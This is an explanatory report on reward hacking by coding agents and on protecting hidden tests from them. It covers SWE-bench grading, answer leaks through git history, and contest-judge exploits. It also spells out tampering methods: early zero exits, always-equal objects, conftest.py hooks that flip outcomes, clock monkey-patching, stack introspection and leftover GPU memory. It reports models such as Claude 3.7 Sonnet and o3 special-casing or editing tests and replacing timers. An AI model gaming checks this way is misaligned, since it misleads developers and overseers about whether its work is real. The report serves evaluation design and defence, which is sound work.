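# Keeping hidden tests out of a coding agent's sight and reach

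## What hidden tests are for and how an agent can reach them

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands on a computer. Such agents produce far more code than anyone can read, so the people who train and compare them judge the code by running tests, which are short programs that call the code with chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct results. The agent may read and run the visible tests while it works. Hidden tests decide the grade, and the agent should neither see nor change them. Code that returns the right outputs for inputs its author never saw probably works, but an author who could see the inputs may have written little more than a list of the outputs. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its measured score without doing the task that the score should measure, and a hidden test within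 the agent's reach gives it an opportunity to do so.

### From a bug report to a score

An agent usually works in a container, an isolated file system and set of processes on a larger machine. In *FrogNano*, a report on training a small coding agent, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave their model five tools: three to read, write and edit files, one to find files by name, and a shell that can run any command. The model receives a short instruction and a description of the problem. It replies with one or more tool calls, receives their output, and continues until it sends a reply with no tool call, which ends the attempt. The harness (all the software around the agent and the grader, including the container and settings) then collects the changes to the files.

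The tasks come mostly from public GitHub repositories. The best-known collection is SWE-bench, from 2023, and its most used part is SWE-bench Verified, 500 Python tasks that human annotators screened for clear wording and fair tests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes how one of these tasks is built. Someone has reported a bug in an "issue", and a programmer has fixed it and added tests to show that the bug is gone. The benchmark's builders restore the repository to the base commit, its state just before the project accepted the fix. They give the agent this state and the text of the issue, but withhold the human fix, called the reference patch or gold patch, and the tests that came with it.

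Grading uses two lists of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the base commit and must pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, so a patch that breaks something else gets no credit. In one task from Django, a Python web framework, a default sort order wrongly affected how database queries grouped rows. The reference patch makes one existing loop conditional, and a single fail-to-pass test checks the result.

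Pass-to-pass tests are less hidden than fail-to-pass tests. Most pass-to-pass tests are already in the repository, where the agent can read and run them, though it does not know which ones will count. The fail-to-pass tests were added with the fix and do not exist at the base commit, so an agent that has their text must have got it from somewhere else.

A task's builders run its tests twice to check that the task works at all. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen language models, describes the usual rule that the test script must fail on the buggy repository and pass once the reference patch is in place. This shows only that the tests can distinguish those two versions of the code. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) set a much higher ideal in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, where the tests should pass every solution that satisfies the instruction and fail all others. They checked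 the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, against that standard and had to repair or retire 480.

The grader is the program that runs the hidden tests and scores the outcome. SWE-bench's grader receives the agent's work as a patch, a text file listing the changed lines. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, the grader applies the patch to the repository in a container, runs the tests, saves their output in a log and writes a result for each task. The code published in SWE-bench's *Harness API* counts a task as fully resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test succeeds. A skipped fail-to-pass test counts as a failure, because otherwise a patch that caused all of these tests to be skipped would earn full marks.

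The same code determines the outcome by reading the log, where a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines. So the grader also checks the exit status, a number that shows whether the test command ended normally, and rejects a run that ended in an error if its log shows no failure. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Agent?* that this catches a forged log only when the test command also exits with an error.

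### Two jobs for the same tests

Reinforcement learning uses test scores to update the model. Kim and colleagues let their model attempt each task eight times. An attempt that passes all the grading tests gets a reward of 1, minus a deduction if it ran too long, and any other attempt gets 0. The training program then gives each attempt a weight A = (R − mean) / standard deviation, where R is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards. If two of the eight attempts pass with no deduction, the mean is 0.25, each pass gets a weight of about +1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. The update makes the text the model produced in passing attempts, including both reasoning and commands, more likely and the text from failed attempts less likely. The program drops tasks on which all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, because they provide no training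 signal. The final model was trained in five rounds of 200 updates, each covering 256 attempts.

This arithmetic is the same however an attempt passes. If one of the two successful attempts downloaded the published fix, the download command gets the same +1.7 as the debugging in the other. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run on a mixture of tasks. On one set of coding tasks, models recovered the target code from leftover copies in 12.33% of all attempts and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward, which the update then reinforced.

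Hidden tests can also serve as an independent check. Developers run them on the model periodically and record the score, but never include it in the reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment built around this separation. The model has to combine given numbers into a target number, and it can edit both the file with its answer and the file with the test. Its reward is 1 if the test file reports success. A separate true score, which training never uses, measures whether the arithmetic solves the original puzzle. Reward hacking can then be defined exactly as a reward of 1 with a true score of 0. In some runs the reward climbed while the true score collapsed, so the reward curve alone would have looked like progress.

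*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the "reward hacking gap" as an agent's pass rate on visible tests minus its pass rate on hidden ones. Agents build whole programs, such as a database, against visible tests that each try one feature. The hidden tests combine the same features. The gap revealed a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorized test inputs. However, it also reflects inability. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they could not make the parts of a large program work together, even without any exploit.

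In practice the two jobs can overlap. Kim and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to choose which version of the model to carry into the next round, though they never used it as a reward. Using a check this way puts some pressure on the model, but much less than using it as a reward would.

### Four ways the secret fails

An agent may read the hidden tests or the answer if it has read access to a place where they are stored, and a container has many such places. The repository's history may still hold the later commit with the fix, and a package installed for some other purpose may contain the repaired code. The agent may also find the answer over the network. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's account of training a language model, describes an agent that raised the possibility of a more recent fix, installed a published version of the package it was repairing, and inspected the source. Answer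 retrieval means obtaining the reference patch or the hidden tests during a run instead of working out a solution. Even careful graders can be inconsistent in judging it. Kim and colleagues report in their main text that no hacks took effect, but an appendix presents a rewarded attempt at the Django task above as a confirmed and effective case.

A model can also reproduce an answer it memorized in training, without any access during the run. This problem is known as contamination. Brand and Denain rated the risk as high for SWE-bench Verified because its tasks come from only twelve popular repositories and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers stop relying on the benchmark. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact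 details of the problem statement for some tasks.

An agent can also infer what the hidden tests will check from files it is supposed to have, using the visible tests, the wording of the issue or the habits of the project. Part of this is good engineering, since a programmer who thinks about which cases a tester would try writes better code. But secrecy has failed if the agent writes code to pass the tests it guesses instead of doing the task, and weak tests make that easy. Dan and colleagues found a task that asked for a cache, a store of recent results, whose hidden tests checked only the error cases, so a cache that never stored or found anything passed.

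The last way is test tampering, which means changing the tests, the test runner or its report so that wrong code passes. This requires write access to something the grader runs or reads. If grading happens in the container the agent used, the agent can tamper with almost anything the grader relies on. Dan and colleagues scripted an agent that edited no source files but replaced the Python interpreter with a program that printed a pass, and the old harness gave it full marks. Grading the patch in a fresh container prevents this, but a narrower route remains because the grader still has to run the submitted code. Houlamy and colleagues stress that an agent continues to act through its code after its own run has ended.

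File permissions and network rules therefore help against reading and tampering, but not against memory or inference. Houlamy and colleagues, who built one of the strictest graders so far, list published tests and solutions, and tests too weak for the task, among the threats their design does not try to stop.

### An invented example

In a made-up case, an agent has to write a function that returns the number of days in a given month of a given year. Three visible tests cover January, February and April 2023. Five hidden tests cover November and December 2023, and February in 1900, 2000 and 2024, which need the leap-year rules. The hidden tests run in the agent's own container. The developers also keep a sealed check somewhere the agent has never had access to, where they can rerun the five hidden tests or run five new ones that cover June, July and September 2023, and February in 2020 and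 2100.

Four agents submit solutions. The first writes the function properly. The second stores the three visible answers and returns 31 for everything else. The third finds the file with the hidden tests, stores all eight answers and also returns 31 for everything else. The fourth leaves the function empty and changes the test runner to report every test as passed.

| Solution | Visible tests, agent's container | Hidden tests, agent's container | Same hidden tests, sealed | New tests, sealed |
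|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Visible answers hardcoded | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Hidden tests read | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Test runner altered | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

All four agents score the same on the visible tests. On the hidden tests in the agent's container, the hardcoder gets December right by luck but still fails, while the other three get perfect scores. Rerunning those tests in a sealed environment exposes the agent that altered the test runner, but not the one that read the tests. Only the new tests single out the honest solution, and even they would miss a fifth agent that had copied or remembered a correct function from the internet. That function would pass because it works, but the result wouldn't show whether the agent could have written it.

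Real training data show a similar ordering. In the attempts that *The Verification Horizon* analyses, those that retrieved a solution passed 72.34% of the time, compared with an average of 59.99% overall and 51.62% for those that overfitted to visible tests. The correlations are weak, but training rewards retrieving solutions and penalizes overfitting to visible tests.

Now suppose the function is one of thousands of training tasks, and the developers notice the altered runner and lock it. Over the following weeks, the reward on the hidden tests rises from 40% to 80%, while the score on the new sealed tests stays at 40%. Better functions would have raised both, so the model has most likely moved to another exploit that nobody has looked for yet, such as reading the test file. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a small-scale example of this.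 A very small model earned extra reward for each emphatic word it used, such as "actually" or "indeed", and a monitor penalized the words it could detect. The monitor could not detect "indeed", and the trained model used that word consistently.

A flat score on the sealed tests is a reason to read the transcripts of the agent's runs, but it does not prove reward hacking by itself, since sealed tests that reject correct code would also hold the score down. If the sealed tests are sound, a disagreement between the two graders is good evidence of hacking. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) ran a strict evaluator, used only for auditing, alongside a leaky grader that loaded the model's own files. The researchers then read 400 submissions labelled as reward hacks and found that all of them were labelled correctly.

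If the check leaks in the same way as the reward, both scores rise and the developers see what looks like success. Something close to this happened to the Qwen team when they trained a model without a monitor for shortcuts. The model passed about 78% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark outside the training tasks. *The Verification Horizon* reports that 36.49% of attempts passed cleanly and another 41.35% passed after behaviour that the monitor flags, such as looking up the original fix.

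## Contest judges, program repair and the first code benchmarks, 2006–2023

Programming contest organizers had to deal with these failures long before language models could write code. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for secondary school students, a human evaluator once sat at each contestant's computer, typed in the test data and checked the output on the screen. According to the IOI's website, that practice ended in 1994. Contest software now compiles a contestant's source code, runs the program on secret inputs and compares the output with the correct answers. The program runs in a sandbox, a restricted area that should keep it away from the rest of the machine.

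### Attacks on contest judges

In *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (2006), Michal Forišek catalogued the ways a submission could defeat a contest system. He had tried almost all of them on test installations, and he knew that contestants had attempted many of them.

One attack replaced the small file-comparison tool that the judging software called to check each submission's output. The attacker's submission produced no output. Instead, it wrote a new program to disk under the tool's name, and the judging software ran that program. The replacement copied the correct output into the contestant's file, reported no differences and deleted itself, so the judging software worked normally for the next submission. Twenty years later, Dan and colleagues scripted an agent that used the same trick, replacing the Python interpreter.

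Secret files could leak before the submission ran. Some languages let a source file include the text of another file during compilation, so a contestant who guessed where the judge kept the model solution could submit one line that included it. Sandboxing the running program does not prevent this, because the compiler reads the file. Forišek advised organizers to restrict the compiler too, and ideally to keep most of the secret material off the machine that handles submissions.

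A third method used the judge's feedback. Many contests told contestants how their program had ended and how much memory it had used. Forišek sketched a program that could reveal 7 bits of the secret input with each submission, 5 through the amount of memory it used and 2 through the way it ended (a wrong answer, a crash, a timeout or a division by zero). With enough submissions, a contestant could write a program that was wrong in general but right on the judge's data. This worked especially well when every answer was yes or no. For some types of contest, Forišek saw no way to prevent this and could only recommend less informative feedback and better test data.

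He also found several judges that searched the source code for forbidden commands, and he got past them by disguising the commands. He advised intercepting what a program does when it runs instead of inspecting its source code.

Fifteen years later, Martin Mareš (2021), in *Security of Grading Systems*, found some of these holes closed and others still open. Organizers still left secret inputs, and sometimes the correct outputs, where a submission could read them. The IOI had also created a new weakness in 2010 by starting to link each solution with a small grader, so that both ran in one process and shared its memory. The organizers gave the grader's variables cryptic names and had it include a secret string in its output, but some contestants still cheated successfully.

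Mareš described an attack on this design that requires no knowledge of the grader's internals. Suppose the task is to guess a number with at most 20 questions, and the grader counts them. The solution copies the whole running process, asks its questions in the copy, and passes the answers back to the original, where the count has not changed. He concluded that nobody can maintain a proper security boundary between a solution and a grader inside one process. For ordinary tasks, he wanted all checking to happen outside the sandbox after the solution has stopped.

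The contests also needed a rule for contestants who learned the test data through feedback. The IOI's *ISC procedures and policies* quotes the 2021 rule, which counts this as cheating only if the submission would solve significantly fewer cases on changed test data. Researchers who study automatic bug fixing had already tested the same thing by experiment, checking whether a program still works on inputs that nobody fitted it to.

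### Repair programs that satisfied the tests

An automated repair tool takes a buggy program and a set of tests, and looks for a patch that makes every test pass. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, uses a method modelled on biological evolution. It generates random patches by deleting pieces of code or copying them from elsewhere in the same program. It then runs the tests on each patched version, favours the versions that pass more of them, and recombines and mutates those to make the next generation. Although GenProg was not designed to cheat, its search found some of the same ways to cheat as Forišek's contestants.

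*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes cases in which GenProg, an automated program repair tool, met the scoring criteria without doing the intended task. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, the scoring limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, using almost none.

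Other experiments stored the expected output in text files and rewarded programs for coming close to it. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken suddenly got perfect scores. The experimenters had let candidates write to the expected-output files, and their scoring function gave full marks whenever the files were missing. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, so every other candidate got a perfect score too. Giving each candidate a fresh copy of the files would have confined the damage to one program.

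Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often such things happen. These cases were also easy to notice, because people tend to check an empty list or a sudden run of perfect scores. An incorrect patch that passes the tests and looks reasonable is harder to catch.

### A second set of tests

Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), measured how often repair tools produce patches of that kind. Most earlier evaluations had used the same tests to build a patch and to judge it. Smith and colleagues used two independent sets of tests, and took their programs from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Davis. About 200 students had written small C programs for six assignments, and their saved submissions included 998 distinct buggy versions. The instructor had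 written one set of tests from each assignment's description. The researchers generated the other set mostly with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program to find inputs that reach every branch of its code.

The researchers ran GenProg and a second tool, TrpAutoRepair, which tries random single edits, on the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. Each tool received either all of those tests or a sample of 25%, 50% or 75% of them, and made 20 attempts per version in each condition, 62,240 in total. Whenever a tool found a patch that passed every test it had received, the researchers ran the KLEE tests on the patched program. They also tried a third tool, AE, less extensively.

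| Tool | Buggy programs it patched | Held-out tests passed, median patch | Held-out tests passed, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 59.9% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| TrpAutoRepair | 57.1% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| AE | 35.7% | 50.0% | 64.2% |

Every patch counted in these figures passed all the tests the tool could use. Patches built with more of the instructor's tests did better on the held-out set. But when the original program already passed most of its tests, a patch from GenProg or TrpAutoRepair was more likely to lower the number of held-out tests passed than to raise it.

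In one example, a student's function for finding the middle of three numbers failed when the third number was the answer and the second was smaller than the first. GenProg, this time working from the KLEE tests, added a rule that returns the third number if the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six KLEE tests had a second number smaller than the first, and its inputs were 2, 0 and 1, so the third number happened to be the answer. The patched function passed all six tests, but for 6, 2 and 8 it returned 8 instead of 6. It failed two of the instructor's seven tests, one more than the student's original.

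The students submitted their code to a grader with its own hidden tests. It reported how many tests the code passed but never showed the tests, and students could resubmit without limit until the deadline. Their final programs also failed many of the KLEE tests, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues call both results overfitting, but since the students never saw a test, misunderstanding of the assignment could explain many of their failures.

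Reducing GenProg's patches to their smallest working form made no measurable difference to overfitting, and letting several patches for the same bug vote on each output helped slightly at best. The programs in the study had at most 24 lines in the instructor's version, so its percentages may not apply to large software. Le, Thung and colleagues later found overfitting also in repair tools that construct patches through logical analysis of the program rather than random search.

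### Benchmarks for language models

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, an OpenAI benchmark of 164 small Python problems. The model receives the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. Generation stops when the model starts on something else, such as another function. A program then runs the function against an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

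To guard against contamination, Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand. They had trained their model on a large share of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from a single contest site. They also ran the generated code in a sandbox, because generated programs are often wrong and code learned from public sources might be malicious. The sandbox put an emulated layer between the program and the host computer, and a firewall blocked all network connections except those needed to run the experiment. Its stated goals were to stop programs from modifying the host or network, gaining a lasting foothold there, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. These goals concern the security of OpenAI's computers and do not include protecting the benchmark score from the programs being tested.

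OpenAI took similar care when it released its evaluation code, *human-eval*. It switched off the line that executes the model's output so that users have to read a warning before they enable it. According to the comments in a copy of the code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one function disables destructive operations so that generated code cannot interfere with the test, for example by killing other processes or deleting files. The comments also include a warning that the function is not a security sandbox.

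Chen and colleagues also showed how much a hidden test can contribute when it selects among answers. They generated n = 200 samples for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would pass:

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 10 of the 200 samples for a problem are correct, a single sample passes 5% of the time, but a set of 100 contains a correct one more than 99.9% of the time. The paper's model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. The paper notes that the second figure assumes a selector that knows the tests in advance.

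*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) moved from single functions to whole repositories, with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The form of the submission stayed the same. A search program selected files that seemed relevant to an issue, and the model wrote a patch from the issue and the text of those files. The model had no tools and no direct access to the repository.

Once the model's patch was complete, the grader restored the repository, installed the software, added the hidden tests and then applied the patch. A patch that edited a test file would therefore have changed the hidden version of that file. This weakness mattered little at the time, because the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, and fewer than half of its patches could be applied to the code.

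Jimenez and colleagues excluded from the model's input any comments on the issue written after work on the fix had begun, because these might give away the solution. They also considered whether a model might reproduce a newer version of the project from memory. Given the files that the human fix had edited, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones, and most other models also showed little difference. The researchers concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" in this way, but with success rates this low, the comparison could have revealed only a large effect.

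### What a shell changes

Both benchmarks ran the tests only after the model had finished writing its code. The submitted code could still attack the grader when it ran, as Forišek's contestants had shown, but the model would have had to write the attack without knowing where the files were or whether the attack worked. Withholding the tests until grading therefore seemed enough.

In the setup that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes, a coding agent sees the output of each action before it chooses the next. It can look for the tests by listing directories, and if one command fails, it can read the error and try another. An agent that finds a readable file gets all of its contents at once, while Forišek's contestant had to extract secret data 7 bits at a time.

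To keep the tasks reproducible, Jimenez and colleagues copied each project with its complete history, branches and tags. They made the copies after the projects had accepted the fixes, so the copies contained the answers. Restoring the base commit changes the files in the working directory but does not erase later commits from the stored history. This was harmless in 2023, when the model received only selected text, but in 2025 researchers found agents with shell access reading fixes from such histories.

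A long run also makes a small leak more likely to expose the answer. If each command independently had a 1% chance of revealing it, 100 commands would reveal it 63% of the time. The agent can find the answer without looking for it, because a search for the faulty function can also return a repaired copy.

Any changes an agent makes outside its patch remain when the grader starts in the same container, much as the answer files stayed missing for the other candidates in the repair experiment. By 2024 and 2025, language models were altering tests and test runners.

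## Models that altered tests and test runners, 2024–2025

Most Python projects run their tests with pytest. Suppose a grader uses it to check the function from the earlier example, which should return the number of days in a month. The grader starts pytest as a new process with its own memory. pytest finds and loads the configuration files and test files in the working directory. A test file loads the agent's function, calls it for February 2024 and checks that the result is 29. pytest records whether each test passed or failed, prints a summary, and exits with status 0 if nothing failed. The grader then reads the exit status, the printed log, or both.

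The agent's function runs in the same process as pytest. Python doesn't isolate pieces of code that share a process, so the function can inspect or replace pytest's functions and variables, or end the program. Mareš warned contest organizers about this arrangement in 2021. Their contestants had to guess how the judge's software worked, but pytest is public and thoroughly documented, so a language model may have learned from its training data where a test run is vulnerable.

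### How submitted code can falsify a test run

The simplest method is to end the run early. By convention, exit status 0 means success. pytest normally sets the status after the last test, but a function can end the whole process immediately and set the status itself. If the days-in-a-month function exits with status 0 when the test calls it, the grader receives that 0 even though the result was never compared with 29. The grader relies on the false assumption that a 0 can only come from pytest after all the tests have run. A grader that also requires a "passed" line for every test would reject the run, unless the function printed those lines before exiting. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a later training environment that deliberately left early exits and hard-coded answers possible, with a patched copy as a control.

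Submitted code can also control how a test compares values. In *ImpossibleBench*, an evaluation whose tests contradict the instructions, some models wrote objects that Python treats as equal to anything. When a test checks whether a result equals 29, Python runs a method that belongs to the result's type. For ordinary numbers, this method compares the values, but an agent can return an object of a new type whose method always returns "true". Writing the 29 first makes no difference, because the number's method does not recognize the new type and Python falls back on the object's method. The test runs to the end, and pytest records a pass.

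A configuration file can falsify the whole test report, whereas the always-equal object affects only one comparison at a time. pytest automatically loads any file named conftest.py that it finds alongside the tests. Projects normally use this file for tasks such as preparing a temporary database, but it can also register hooks, which are functions that pytest calls at fixed moments, including when it records each test's outcome. A hook can change that outcome from "failed" to "passed". A grader that doesn't check whether every configuration file in the directory came from the project would miss the change even if it compared pytest's log with its exit status, because pytest derives both from the recorded outcomes.

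If an agent deletes or edits a visible test, the grader can copy the original back before it runs anything, but this does not stop an agent from adding a file that changes how the tests run. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found that SWE-bench restores the files that the project's own test changes touched but leaves any other file the agent created, so a new conftest.py survives. The researchers wrote a nine-line conftest.py by hand that made almost every SWE-bench task pass, and used it as the opening example for their audit of ten benchmarks. A file that changes how pytest behaves may have no original to restore, so the grader would have to account for everything pytest loads.

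When a task rewards speed, submitted code can also tamper with the clock. The grader measures the running time by reading the clock before and after the code runs. Code in the same process can replace the clock function with one that returns almost the same time whenever the grader calls it, so the program appears to finish instantly. This kind of replacement, called monkey-patching, works equally well on a function that calculates the score. The grader relies on a function's name still referring to the original function, which Python does not guarantee.

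### Calling the function from a separate process

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* describes a remedy for tasks that ask for a single function. Its experiments used contest problems in which the function takes one string and returns another. The grader that set the reward ran pytest and was vulnerable to early exits, objects that compare equal to anything, and conftest.py files. Alongside it, the researchers ran a strict evaluator that does not use pytest. This evaluator loads the solution and its helper files in a separate process, calls the function directly on the same test inputs, converts each returned value to text in a standard form, and compares that text with the expected output.

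An early exit now ends only the separate process, so no value comes back and the evaluator counts a failure. An always-equal object fails because the evaluator compares text and never uses the object's own definition of equality. The object may still control its text form, but it would have to produce the correct answer to pass. A conftest.py file does nothing because only pytest would have loaded it.

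A function that stores the tested answers and looks them up still passes, because it returns the right values in the ordinary way. Two of the four models trained in the experiments were Qwen models, and they passed the strict evaluator mainly by hard-coding answers. Detecting hard-coded answers requires new inputs, as in the days-in-a-month example.

If the evaluator passes the expected outputs to the process that runs the solution, the solution can search that process's memory for them. The method is also hard to apply to whole repositories, where tests call many functions, rely on prepared files and databases, and often use features of pytest itself. Even for single functions, converting everything to text can hide an error, such as returning the string "29" when the task asked for the number.

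The researchers labelled a submission as a reward hack only if it passed under pytest, failed under the strict evaluator, and contained code for one of the three tricks. They required the code because the strict evaluator could reject a submission for reasons unrelated to cheating. A trick outside those three would go uncounted. The labels they checked by hand were split evenly between early exits and conftest.py files, so the check did not cover always-equal objects.

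The researchers had described the tricks to these models in the prompt or in earlier training documents, so the experiments could show whether a model would use a trick but not whether it would find one without being told about it. The cases that developers and evaluators reported in 2025 are better evidence on the second question.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, Anthropic described test-related cheating in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card, the report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. During evaluations, the model had occasionally special-cased the tests by writing code that recognized the tested inputs and returned the expected values instead of solving the general problem. It had also sometimes edited the tests to match what its code produced.

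The model usually began by writing a general solution, running the tests, looking at the failures and trying again. After several failed attempts, it sometimes added a special case for the test it could not pass. This happened most often when the tests conflicted or when a general approach did not handle unusual inputs. The model often labelled the special case in a comment, so a programmer reading the code could have found it.

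Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The card does not describe the training tasks, but the weighting rule explained earlier suggests why hard tasks would encourage special-casing. Under that rule, a single pass among eight attempts gets a weight of about +2.6, while two passes get about +1.7 each. If all the honest attempts at a hard task fail and one special-cased attempt passes, such a rule reinforces the special-casing more strongly than it would on an easier task, where more attempts pass.

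User testing had missed the problem because it was rare in ordinary use and appeared mainly after repeated failures in long programming sessions. A separate check of the model's reasoning in 9,833 varied conversations also found no reward hacking. Automated classifiers detected the problem in the training transcripts. Anthropic introduced partial fixes before release. It also advised developers to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for long cycles of editing and testing a single file, comments that mention particular tests, and unexpected changes to test files.

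Neither behaviour required control of the grader. A grader with clean copies of the tests can restore any that were edited, but special-cased code passes even when the tests run in a separate process, and fails only on inputs it was not written to handle. A programmer using the model at work may have no second copy of the tests, however, and would then see only that everything passed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 with a system card that included dedicated evaluations of reward hacking (Anthropic, 2025).

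### METR's findings on o3

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent 15 days testing early versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It detected attempts by o3 at reward hacking, or gaming the scoring, in roughly 1% of all task attempts, and the rate varied widely between tasks. OpenAI (2025) summarized the results in the models' system card that April.

One task in RE-Bench, METR's collection of AI research engineering problems, required the agent to speed up a GPU operation. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring. In at least some of these, it replaced the calls to the timing functions so that they would record a minimal runtime. METR counted successful hacks as zero when it estimated the model's abilities.

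According to Wang and colleagues, METR found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked in more than 30% of evaluation runs. That figure cannot apply to everything METR tested if the overall rate for o3 was about 1%. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week replication project, associates METR's unusually high rates with RE-Bench, so the two figures most likely describe different sets of tasks. A developer who quotes a single rate for a model can therefore make hacking seem more or less common than it is.

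Stack introspection, one of the techniques that Wang and colleagues list from METR's work, leaves the clock and the tests unchanged. It lets a running function look up which functions called it and read their variables. If the grader computes the correct answer before it calls the submitted code, that code can find the answer in the grader's variables and return it, which passes any comparison with the expected value. Running the submitted code in a separate process prevents this, as long as the answer never enters that process.

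In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR attributed the hacking to misalignment, arguing that the models are aware that users do not want this behaviour and cheat anyway. METR had found and catalogued cases using simple automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning. When it evaluated GPT-5, an automated review of the model's reasoning again detected many cases of cheating.

An experiment in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card gives a reason for caution about monitoring a model's reasoning. Anthropic took two sets of multiple-choice questions and asked the model each question twice, with and without a clue that pointed to one answer. One type of clue was grader code that revealed which answer it would accept. In both sets, when the model switched to the revealed answer, its reasoning never acknowledged the grader code as the cause.

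METR's own experiments suggest how both findings can be true. When a model could use a clue only by working something out in writing, its reasoning almost always contained enough evidence for an automated monitor to detect this. A model can copy a letter from visible grader code without working anything out, but to replace a timer it usually has to find the scoring script, understand how the script measures time and test a change, which probably leaves more evidence in its reasoning.

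METR observed all of its cases during evaluations. They show that o3 would tamper with a scorer it could reach, but they cannot show whether o3 learned this from faulty training tasks or worked it out from general knowledge of programming.

### Sakana AI's false speedups

In February 2025, two months before the o3 results, false runtimes publicly embarrassed the Japanese company Sakana AI. It had presented the AI CUDA Engineer that month. The system writes kernels, small programs that run on a GPU, using the chip maker Nvidia's CUDA platform. It starts from a task written in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and prompts language models to write an equivalent but faster kernel. It then checks each kernel's output, measures its runtime and uses successful kernels to guide the next proposals.

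Sakana AI's system searches for faster kernels without training the models. Selection alone can still favour an exploit, as GenProg had shown, because a kernel that gets a falsely fast measurement counts as progress and influences later kernels. Sakana AI reported a median speedup of 1.34 times over ordinary PyTorch across 250 tasks. Two operations supposedly ran 381 and 147 times faster.

Outside analysts could not confirm the performance gains that Sakana AI claimed for its "AI CUDA Engineer". The company admitted later the same month that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

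Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark from which the 250 tasks came, explains how a flaw of this kind can work. The grader first runs the reference program, whose correct output is stored in a region of GPU memory. When the grader releases that region, the correct numbers remain in it. The submitted kernel then receives the same region for its own output. A kernel that does nothing is extremely fast and still passes, because the grader treats the leftover numbers as the kernel's output. Overwriting the region with meaningless values before the kernel runs would expose the trick.

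By September 2025, researchers at the company had rebuilt both the system and its evaluation. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the new version on 200 of the original tasks and found an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded flawed tasks. Individual kernels had achieved false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Just four false speedups of 80 times among 200 tasks would add about 1.6 to the average. The remaining 1.49 suggests that the system also produced some real improvements.

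The excluded tasks had problems apart from the memory exploit. METR had identified about 40 problematic tasks in the benchmark. Some had outputs so close to zero that rounding error could be as large as the answer, and others had outputs that barely changed when the inputs did. A kernel could skip much of the calculation on such a task and still seem correct. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that checks each kernel with several input sizes and starting values, and estimates its runtime in more than one way.

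A related exploit arose during reinforcement learning, where it could change the model itself. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained to write faster kernels on the same benchmark. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, but the benchmark's timer covered only the main one. The model learned to put work on additional streams, so the timer stopped while the GPU was still calculating. Of 250 kernels from early training, 82 used this trick, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18 times. The researchers fixed this by making the timer wait for every stream to finish.

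The fault in this case lay in what the timer covered. The model had not altered or replaced the clock, so protecting the timing functions from replacement would not have helped. Moving the clock to a separate process would add the time needed to start the program and transfer data to the measurement, and Lange and colleagues note that overhead outside the GPU can already dominate the measurement for small kernels.

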